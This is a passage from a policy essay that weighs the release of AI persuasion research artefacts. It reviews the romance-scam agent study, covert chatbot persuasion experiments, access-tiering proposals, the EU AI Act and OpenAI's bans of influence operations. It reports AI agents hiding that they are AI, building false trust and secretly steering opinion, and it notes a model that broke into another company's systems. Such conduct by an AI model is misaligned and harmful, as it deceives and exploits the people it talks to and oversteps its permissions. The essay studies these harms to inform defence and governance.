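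The release benefits other researchers, who can now try their own detectors on the subtle texts. But the team didn't measure whether any of the texts change readers' minds. The subtle ones may escape detection partly because they contain less persuasion. They are also single passages averaging about 80 words, which makes them a poor guide to conversations that build trust over days.

### Data for a detector can also train a persuader

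People could use a good detector. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, the human players told one another 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients spotted five. The main objection to releasing examples of manipulative messages is that they can teach manipulation as well as detection.

The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on what the collection contains. To train a detector, a developer needs texts labeled as manipulative or harmless. Those texts are enough to train a model that imitates manipulation, but a developer who wants to improve on the examples also needs to know how readers reacted. Neither Persuaficial nor the collection of 134,136 attacks includes that information. The DebunkBot release would be more useful for building a persuasive model, because researchers can tell from it which participants changed their minds. However, it is fairly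 small, and its bot was arguing people out of conspiracy theories.

Detectors can also help attackers directly. Park and colleagues warn that training an AI system against consistency checks could make it a more consistent liar. Someone with a copy of a message filter can rewrite a message until it passes. An attacker can also use a persuader immediately, whereas a detector protects only the people whose messaging service runs it.

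No study seems to have measured whether a release helps defenders more than attackers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the attacker's side with their reward model, but they didn't train a detector on the same conversations. Modzelewski and colleagues measured detection but not persuasion, and Kao and colleagues measured neither.

A direct test would train a detector and a persuader on the same collection of examples, and compare each with a version trained without it. Researchers would have to test the detector on messages from an unfamiliar model, and the persuader on people. Until someone does this, claims that open examples help detectors more than persuaders, or the reverse, are guesses. The case for releasing examples is stronger when they don't record whether anyone was persuaded, since a detector doesn't need that information.

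### How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

Open publication does less harm if AI persuasion mostly fails outside experiments. The best evidence that it does is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

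One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation with a bot that openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes-or-no vote, the covert persuasion shifted it by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

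Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had already pointed out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that people must receive a message as well as accept it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on jobs and money, which people often discuss. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% still never encountered it.

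The covert message also had a weak effect on the people who received it. Adjusting for those who never did only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The survey's timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered immediately after it, while some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

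Some users in the covert group noticed the persuasion, and the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed users harder would be easier to catch, because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies. Auditors could detect it by regularly sending the same questions and looking for changes in the replies, without needing a collection of manipulative messages.

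In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). The results are consistent if the hard part is getting people into the conversation. For a team deciding whether to publish a prompt or a set of transcripts, this suggests that political manipulators lack attention more than skill, since someone who downloads a better persuader still has to find voters who will talk to it.

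Velez and colleagues list reasons why a determined company might persuade people more effectively than their chatbot did. They gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did no extra training to make it persuasive. But other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual, because few people have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues also note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

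These findings have little bearing on fraud. A scammer writes first, chooses the subject and can succeed even if most of the people contacted drop out. Velez and colleagues measured an average change in opinion, but fraud can do serious harm even when the average effect is near zero, if a few people in every thousand lose their savings. They didn't study emotional trust either. Their chatbot helped with tasks such as planning trips, and users' trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The agent in the romance-scam study had a week of personal messages in which to win trust. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments did cover money and health, list companionship and romance among the settings that researchers still need to test.

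## The case for restricting the parts most useful for deception

A team that builds a persuasive AI system can publish its findings and defensive material while withholding anything that works as a ready-made tool for deceiving people. The case for this depends on two claims: that a finished tool helps a fraudster much more than a description of it does, and that defenders and critics can do most of their work without the tool. The romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues supports the first claim fairly well, but withholding material hindered the study's critics more than the second claim implies.

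### Where the idea comes from

In 2019 the worry was synthetic media, such as altered video, cloned voices and machine-written articles. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorted the dangers of publishing research on it by whom they help. An attention hazard alerts criminals to something they hadn't thought of, such as using a cloned voice for phishing. A data hazard, such as a model, training data or code, helps people with some technical skill. A product hazard is ready-to-use software, which also helps people who can't program or who only want to deceive someone for fun.

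By this reasoning, a finished tool deserves more caution than the paper that describes it. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video. Its creators didn't share their code, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product, which made misuse much less likely. Ovadya and Whittlestone also note that a team can widen access later but can rarely narrow it, which favours caution when the team is unsure.

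Ovadya and Whittlestone didn't recommend a particular policy, and they listed several reasons why restriction might fail. The one most relevant to persuasion is that the ability a whole research field is working toward can be used to harm people. Software that talks convincingly can support people or manipulate them, and researchers can't easily develop one ability without the other.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) doubted that developers could prevent misuse by choosing which files to share. Instructions and code have many uses, and he saw no point at which a recipient knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released their chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code, which produces its replies, because those replies could be offensive. Users could do nothing with the model until they found replacement code online, and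 then they could use all of it.

Shevlane's alternative was structured access, which usually means hosting the software instead of handing it over. The developer watches for abuse, sets rules on who may use the system and for what, and stops users from copying or altering it. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3.

His criticism is strongest when a team removes one part of a tool and publishes the rest. But Gressel and colleagues withheld their whole agent, and most of what they published is useful without it.

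### The seven-day study

Scam compounds divide a romance scam into three stages: first contact, weeks or months of building trust, and the fake investment. Gressel and colleagues asked whether an AI agent could do the trust-building.

The 36 volunteers came from the first author's university and affiliated networks. Four took part only in a pilot and ten dropped out, which left 22 from 12 countries. The volunteers thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online, and learned only at the end that one of their two partners was an AI. An ethics board approved the deception. For seven days, they chatted with each partner on WhatsApp, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The request to install an app came on the last day.

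The agent was mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside a program that split long messages, added typos and delays, kept summaries of earlier days, and restarted the conversation after a long silence.

About ten volunteers installed the AI's app (46% compliance) and four installed the person's (18%). Volunteers also rated their trust in each partner on five-point scales. The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), which includes being willing to confide in the partner without fearing that the partner would use it to hurt them. The gap in perceived reliability, such as keeping promises, could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076). One volunteer called the AI's companionship "almost addictive".

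Several features of the comparison favoured the AI. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training, and did the chatting as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence, so they would probably have done better. The person recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, and they gave different reasons for installing them, so some of the gap may come from the apps. Volunteers typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Constant attention is a real advantage of software, but it makes it hard to tell whether the AI was more skilful or just more available.

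The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. Gressel and colleagues call the compliance gap significant but report no test for it. If ten people complied with the AI and four with the person, an exact test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The paper doesn't give that number. The dropouts may have skewed the results too. Some left for lack of time or interest, so the people who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more.

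Gressel and colleagues argue that real targets might be easier to deceive, because university volunteers tend to know more about technology. But real targets can ignore a stranger, while these volunteers had agreed to talk every day. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

This is good evidence that an AI agent can build trust about as well as a briefly trained person, but weak evidence that it would beat a professional scammer. The argument for restriction requires only the first claim, because software can hold many conversations at once.

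### Tests of existing safeguards

The team also tested two safeguards that might stop such an agent. One was the moderation software from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which failed on the romance-scam dialogues. Meta's tool did much better on other scams, flagging 97.6% of synthetic tax-scam conversations and 75.6% of fake-overpayment ones. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, but always because of an innocent message. Romance scams consist mostly of kind messages, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little to flag. The failure of the OpenAI and Google tools is less surprising because they look for abusive language instead of fraud.

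The other safeguard was the expectation that a model will admit to being an AI. The researchers gave the agent's prompt to three commercial models and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. The models never admitted it in any of the 300 answers. The newest of the three is from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in August 2025. These companies can change their models and filters, and they didn't need a public copy of the agent to act on the warning.

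### What the team published and withheld

The paper's open-science statement and Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, set out the division.

| Artefact | Decision | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic conversations, 250 of them romance scams | Published | Test or train a detector, or imitate the messages |
| Code that generates the conversations | Published | Write examples of new kinds of scam |
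| Code for the filter tests | Published | Repeat the tests or try another filter |
| Agent code and system prompts | Withheld | Run the agent |
| Code for the self-disclosure tests | Withheld | Check whether a model keeps up a human persona |
| Interview transcripts | Withheld | Study the compounds, or identify survivors |
| Scam playbook | Withheld | Train scammers or instruct an AI |
| Volunteers' chats and trust scores | Not listed | Recompute the results; the chats could also train a persuader |

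The team withholds material because of the risk of misuse and its duty to protect the privacy of the people it studied. The privacy reason is very strong for the interviews, because many of the interviewees had escaped trafficking and could be in danger if recognised.

The version of the paper that USENIX published and the artefact appendix both omit the offer to share the agent's code with verified researchers. Neither gives a way to apply, so the code is withheld rather than released on request.

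The interviews suggest that the agent's code would help scam compounds. The team spoke to 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. It began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed after that said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Scammers used it mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody reported software that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The compounds already had playbooks, fake investment sites and ways to launder money, so the main thing they lacked was an agent that could build trust unaided.

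Withholding the code probably does little to stop the largest syndicates. They employ AI specialists, and insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model. The paper also names the models and includes a diagram of the agent, so a good programmer could build something similar. The code would most help a small-time fraudster who can't do that, unless a comparable agent is already public. Ovadya and Whittlestone had this kind of user in mind when they described product hazards.

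### Where the sorting gets difficult

Some of the published files could also help a scammer. In the generating code, one model writes both sides of a scam conversation and another checks the quality. The artefact appendix explains how to add new kinds of scam. The code can't talk to a victim, but a developer could use its output to train a model that can. The paper also lists the playbook's main tactics, with sample lines for each. Publishing these weakens the restriction on the playbook, but it is hard to avoid because people who build detectors need to know what to look for.

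Researchers can avoid some of this overlap by using material that is already public. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,000 short dialogues from film scripts, in which people marked the manipulation, the technique and the weakness it exploited. Publishing these dialogues puts nobody's private messages at risk and gives a scammer little that a film wouldn't. But they average six or seven turns, while a romance scam can run for months without an obviously manipulative line. Data this safe to publish may be a poor match for the scams that detectors most need to catch.

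Detectors may also need some restriction, because attackers can learn from them. In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) weigh this risk against the needs of journalists and civil-society groups, who have asked for tools to spot fakes.

### The cost to critics

Conferences such as USENIX Security ask volunteer researchers to check whether a paper's files work and whether they reproduce its results. The paper's authors list the claims to test. Gressel and colleagues listed two, both about the filters. Under "Excluded Claims" they put the findings about trust and about the scam compounds, because evaluating these would have required the agent code and the interviews.

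The evaluators could not reproduce the result people are most likely to cite the paper for, that the AI won more trust and compliance than a person. They could reproduce the filter results, which take 14 hours of computing and about $2.50. The paper has all three available badges, including "Results Reproduced", in secartifacts' *Results*, the public list of the conference's evaluations. The badge is correct under the rules, but a reader who doesn't open the appendix could easily think it covers the seven-day study.

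Without the agent, outsiders can't check whether its instructions were comparable to the human partners'. They can't remove the typing delays to see whether the delays mattered, or repeat the study with a newer model. The self-disclosure questions are in the paper, but nobody can ask current models those questions with the same full prompt. Defenders can test filters on conversations that GPT-4.1 invented, but not on messages that the agent sent to real people.

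The team could reduce this drawback by publishing a 22-row table of each volunteer's trust scores and whether they installed each app. Anyone could then recompute the statistics and run the missing test of the compliance gap. The table would be useless to a scammer, and the privacy risk would be small if the team left out age, country and gender. A team that decides which artefacts to release by how they could be used should publish such a table, because its only use is to help critics check the results.

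### Private access for reviewers

Supporters of restriction can reply that a reviewer doesn't need a public copy. USENIX's rules already let authors who can't publish their files submit them for examination by at least two evaluators, who must keep them confidential and may not retain any part of them. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* even includes a procedure for software that performs malicious operations by design, which authors must flag before anyone installs it. Gressel and colleagues could have submitted the agent on these terms.

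With private access, evaluators could have confirmed that the agent works as described, compared the instructions for the two partners, and recalculated the results from the original scores. They could hardly have repeated the experiment in an evaluation period of about four weeks, because they would have needed ethical approval, new volunteers and people to act as the human partners. Private review would have caught errors in the code or analysis, but it wouldn't have shown whether the finding holds for other people.

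The evaluators' access also ends with the evaluation, when they delete their copies. Readers see the badge they awarded but not the evidence behind it. Later critics may have questions that the evaluators never considered. Wongkamjan and colleagues' test of Cicero's persuasion, for instance, appeared two years after Meta released the weights.

A permanent way to request access would serve such critics better. USENIX recommends this for sensitive artefacts, which researchers can deposit on Zenodo, a research archive, while restricting who may download them. Gressel and colleagues already use Zenodo for their public files, so adding a restricted deposit would have taken little technical work. Deciding whom to approve and trusting them not to pass the code on is harder.

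### Terms of use and hosted access

Some teams try to restrict how an artefact is used without choosing each recipient. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) announced a combination of such measures for a dataset of about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets. The tweets in each pair came from the same company within 45 days of each other, and one got clearly more likes. The team trained a fairly small model on pairs like these, and it outscored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their tests of persuasive writing. Likes measure popularity more than changed minds, but the data records which wording worked better, which makes it useful for training.

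The team promised an acceptable-use policy banning fraud, deception and political campaigning, among other things. They said they would enforce it "to the best of our abilities", which isn't reassuring because people can use the file in private. Like a licence, the policy mostly restrains people who already mean to comply.

The rest of the plan was more substantial. Singh and colleagues would first release their benchmark, then the data, 20% at a time, while tracking how persuasive the models submitted to the benchmark became. This could reveal a general rise in ability, but someone training a model for fraud wouldn't submit it. The first batch alone would contain more than 300,000 pairs, which may be enough to train on. The strongest measure was to keep the data in a controlled sandbox at first, which could leave the team with the only copy.

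The equivalent for an agent is Shevlane's structured access. Gressel and colleagues could run the agent on their own server and let approved researchers test it on volunteers. The researchers could change the persona or the underlying model within set limits, and the team could end any session that looked like a scam. These tests would answer many of the critics' questions without giving anyone the code.

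If the team hosted the model, it would see the private messages of volunteers in other researchers' studies, so those volunteers would have to agree to that too. Someone would also have to pay for the server and monitor it for years. Shevlane recognises that this may be too much for an academic lab and suggests a shared service that hosts models from many developers and employs experts to decide who gets access to what.

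### Who should judge requests

The simplest arrangement is for the authors to decide who gets access. They know the artefact best, but they have little training in vetting strangers. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers searching for an applicant on Google to work out whether the person was malicious, and call this method error-prone. Authors also have a conflict of interest when the applicant wants to check their results.

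Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted funders to pay for shared vetting systems instead. Under one option, people or organisations would be audited once and could then get any artefact up to a certain level of risk. They argue that this could make research more open, because teams with no good way to vet people often release nothing. The romance-scam agent is an example of work withheld in this way.

Shevlane considers the objection that his approach gives developers too much power, and replies that outside bodies or governments could make the access decisions. He also argues that open release distributes power less widely than it seems to, because it lets people use a system as they like but gives them no say in how others use it.

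*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in autumn 2026, goes further and takes these decisions away from developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access, for learning, for research and development, and for the most capable systems. An assessor gives a system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures, and the highest one counts:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

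T_C is the tier for capability, including persuasion test results. T_A is for how independently the system acts, T_D for how serious the consequences could be in its field, and T_S for its declared purpose and safety record. The romance-scam agent would probably be in the top tier because it sent messages for a week without anyone approving them. Only vetted organisations could then use it, and the operator would log their activity and could revoke their access.

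The proposal recommends that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, do the assessing, with an international body to set common standards. It favors them over developers, who can act quickly but whose decisions nobody checks, and over laws, which carry authority but are slow and imprecise. It also acknowledges that restriction concentrates capability among fewer people, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish anyway.

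The tiers also leave out much of what a persuasion research team has to decide about, because they apply to models and agents and not to transcripts, playbooks or interview notes. Safety institutes aren't always independent, either. If the UK AI Security Institute judged requests for the transcripts that Hackenburg and colleagues withheld, it would be ruling on access to its own researchers' data. Governments are also potential users of political persuasion, which makes them awkward judges of who may study it.

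For a single study, it would be better to divide the decision about access between the authors and a small outside panel. The authors would say what the artefact can do and what precautions a recipient needs to take. The panel would include someone who knows fraud and someone who knows the research methods, and it would decide whether an applicant meets those conditions. University ethics boards already work in a similar way, with outside experts who review each case and can later withdraw approval. The panel would need to outlast the project and give reasons when it refuses someone, so that authors couldn't use safety as an excuse to turn away a critic.

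## The case for controlling use instead of research artefacts

Restricting access to research files makes sense only if they contain something people can't easily get elsewhere. Supporters of controlling use argue that they rarely do, because any capable chatbot can already persuade. They would leave most artefacts unrestricted and instead control how systems are used on people, through AI companies' controls on accounts, the platforms that carry the messages, rules that make bots identify themselves, and fraud law. OpenAI has come closest to adopting this as policy, though for its own models rather than research files.

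### Persuasion as a general ability

Experiments support the premise fairly well. In work by Hackenburg and colleagues, commercial models given a written prompt beat champion debaters, so withholding that prompt would have left the ability available to anyone willing to write another.

The same ability to persuade can serve good and bad ends, so what makes it wrong is how someone uses it. In a romance scam, the scammer deceives the victim about who is writing and why, then takes their money. A platform, a bank or a court can often see this happening, but someone reviewing a request for a research artefact can only guess whether it will.

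Manipulators also have to reach people. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, says AI helps them produce more content and translate it better but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution (KQED, 2024). A propagandist needs an outlet or a following, and a scammer needs a messaging service and a way to collect the money. Each of these is a place to intervene, whichever model wrote the words. Fraud is also a crime whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

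The argument is weaker for artefacts that give an ordinary chatbot something a better prompt cannot. One example is a reward model trained on thousands of conversations with recorded outcomes.

### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, it graded each model's risk from low to critical in persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high after safeguards. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the definition of the critical level for persuasion, which was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

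The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, and the capability behind it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

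OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but doesn't say which of the five they fail. The most likely is severity, because romance scams ruin people one at a time and it would be hard to blame a single model for hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Novelty is arguable, since propaganda and romance scams are old, but an agent that builds trust with thousands of people at once might count as new because of its scale and cost. Measurement is less of an obstacle, at least for immediate effects, which researchers have measured in tens of thousands of people.

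OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It says it will deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supports technical standards and state laws for recording where media came from.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, agrees that society has to respond to persuasive AI but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, called the company's argument unconvincing and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a research category. OpenAI uses that label for risks that don't meet the criteria but deserve more work, and it promises to develop ways to measure them and to publish summaries where it can. It made no such promise for persuasion, although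 it says it still studies it. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

The change affects when OpenAI has to act. A tracked risk can stop a release, whereas a usage rule takes effect only after someone has the model and breaks the rule.

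OpenAI doesn't appear to have reversed the decision. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to concerns about hacking: an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and a coming model called Astra seemed close to the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Persuasion has meanwhile returned to OpenAI's official documents because of European law.

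### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans supplying or using AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

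A romance-scam agent that talks someone out of their savings fits this description closely, but ordinary political persuasion mostly doesn't. A chatbot that wins an argument by presenting many facts hasn't obviously impaired anyone's judgement, and it would be hard to show that a changed opinion on tax policy caused significant harm. A chatbot that secretly steers its users' political views is a harder case, because the deception is clear but the harm may not be.

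The Act also requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The duty falls on whoever builds the system that talks to people, which may not be the company whose model it runs on. In a romance scam, that would be the scammer, who has every reason to ignore it. The duty therefore mostly affects lawful businesses, such as a company whose sales bot might otherwise pass for a member of staff. The underlying model can't be relied on to reveal that it is an AI either, since the models in the romance-scam study never did.

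Disclosure also doesn't stop persuasion that works by argument. The people who talked to DebunkBot knew it was an AI, and many still changed their minds. The disclosure duty works better against deception that depends on the target believing they're talking to a person, such as a romance scam.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories to the code's safety chapter must all assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, including over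 long conversations.

OpenAI has endorsed the code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets such rules, covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets out three risk tiers, with descriptions and examples, for each risk except manipulation, which has only a paragraph calling the approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing before it. Under the code, signatories should generally set measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI's treatment of manipulation looks thin, although the public document is only a summary of its practices. The manipulation section gives examples about elections and public opinion but doesn't mention fraud.

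Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a capability to test for. Its researchers' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro show that a developer can run such tests. But OpenAI might still doubt the tests' value, because instructing the model to manipulate people made it use more manipulative tactics without making it significantly more influential on policy questions.

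All three rules now apply, and none has a general exemption for open release.

| Rule | Applies from | Openly released systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025, with fines possible since that August | Covered |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Covered |
| Risk duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 | Covered |

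The Act exempts many open-source systems and models from other duties, such as some of the paperwork for general-purpose models. But the risk duties still apply to developers who publish the weights of a model with systemic risk. They also apply to developers who decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but those developers have to show compliance in some other way.

The risk duties don't cover most of what persuasion researchers produce. The small open model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made more persuasive is far below the computing threshold. Someone who trains a large open model further doesn't normally take on the original developer's duties either. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and training a model to persuade needs a tiny fraction of that.

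The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It has no rules on whether a team should publish transcripts, prompts or a scam playbook. European law thus largely places control at the point of use, at least for research on persuasion.

### The accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one Russian and one Iranian. The report is among the best evidence of what account-level control can do.

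The Russian group ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, headed by an invented woman named Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and the local people who did its research apparently did not know who they were working for. The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

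OpenAI could see much of this because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. The reports discussed pay, hiring and firing, which suggested that the Russians controlled the centre rather than just observing it. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia, but the operators got around that by using VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Some of the material had already spread widely by the time OpenAI announced the bans. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company, which the group released during protests in May. In it, the employee claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial. Other fake recordings portrayed Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

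The furthest-reaching case began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring professed Bandera supporters from the country.

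The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly on the conflict between the US and Iran. It used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the announcement. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few reactions, and the group's social media comments attracted little attention.

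OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by impact, and most get a 1 or 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and rated them itself, relying partly on reports by the operatives, who sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. The official denials and the published articles are firmer evidence.

The bans ended the groups' use of those accounts but couldn't remove material already published. Removing it was up to the sites that had carried it. NPR reports that Middle East Monitor had carried at least 21 of the articles and has since taken down the fake authors' pages. The Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post in the community section, had left its posts up.

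The case gives mixed support to control at the point of use. It supports Nimmo's point about distribution, because OpenAI found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. An editor who checked whether an author existed could have stopped an article that no model provider had noticed. But OpenAI caught the Russians partly because they were careless. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. If they had written the memos themselves, OpenAI would have seen much less of the operation.

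These groups also used AI mainly to write, not to talk to their targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case closer to the romance-scam study. OpenAI had banned a network posing as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some messages by prompting ChatGPT by hand and left others to an automated chatbot. Companies can therefore use account bans against such scams too, if the scammers use their services.

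### Users a provider can't ban

A provider can ban someone only because each request comes from an account. It can look for patterns across conversations, link related accounts and close them. When someone runs downloaded weights privately, the developer has no account to close and may not know that the person exists.

Operators can do the risky part of their work elsewhere and keep an account with a hosted service for the rest. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it increasingly encountered groups using several models. One phishing group that it banned had also shown interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

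Banned operators can also return. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the company had banned another set of accounts run by the same operation, which had also been trying to make videos with other companies' tools. After a ban, such a group loses some time and needs a new account. Other companies can make returning harder by sharing information and closing accounts as well, but only where they host the model.

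The idea of controlling use instead of artefacts has a weakness, because controlling use can depend on withholding an artefact. OpenAI can ban ChatGPT users because it withholds the weights of the underlying models. If it published them, it would lose most of its current control over their use for persuasion. Account bans are therefore a reason to host a persuasive model rather than release its weights, but they give little reason to withhold a paper, or a prompt that people would run on a hosted model anyway.

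When people run models privately, the remaining controls are those on platforms, payments and the fraud itself. These have the advantage of applying whichever model is used, but they have gaps. Messaging services can block accounts that contact large numbers of strangers, but a patient scammer may look like a friend, and the commercial filters in the romance-scam study failed to detect the scams from the conversations. Europe's ban on manipulation covers a scam run on a private model as fully as one run on ChatGPT. But the authorities have to find the person responsible, who may be in a guarded compound in a country that won't cooperate.

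### People whose conversations are in the data

Controls on use also don't protect the people in a dataset, because these controls apply only when somebody sends a message, publishes something or takes money. A participant in a persuasion study can be harmed if an employer, a relative or a stranger merely reads what they typed about their health or politics. The reader doesn't need an AI system, so a provider has no account to ban, and reading the data isn't a fraud that the police could investigate.

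European data-protection law gives participants some rights over their personal data, but participants can hardly exercise those rights against readers they don't know about. Someone therefore has to decide who gets the conversations before the team releases them. Supporters of controlling use have to accept restricting access to protect privacy, even if they are right that restricting it to prevent misuse achieves little.

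Controlling use also creates a privacy problem. To find the Russian and Iranian groups, OpenAI had to examine what people typed into ChatGPT. The more closely a provider watches for manipulation, the more of its ordinary users' conversations it has to scan, and some of those are as personal as anything in a research dataset.

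## What a gate still decides once code or comparable models are public

Some people would restrict access to research artefacts, while others would instead control how they are used. They disagree largely about how easily someone who is refused an artefact can find a substitute. The difficulty of finding one can differ between two artefacts from the same project, and it can change when another team releases a model.

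### Marginal risk

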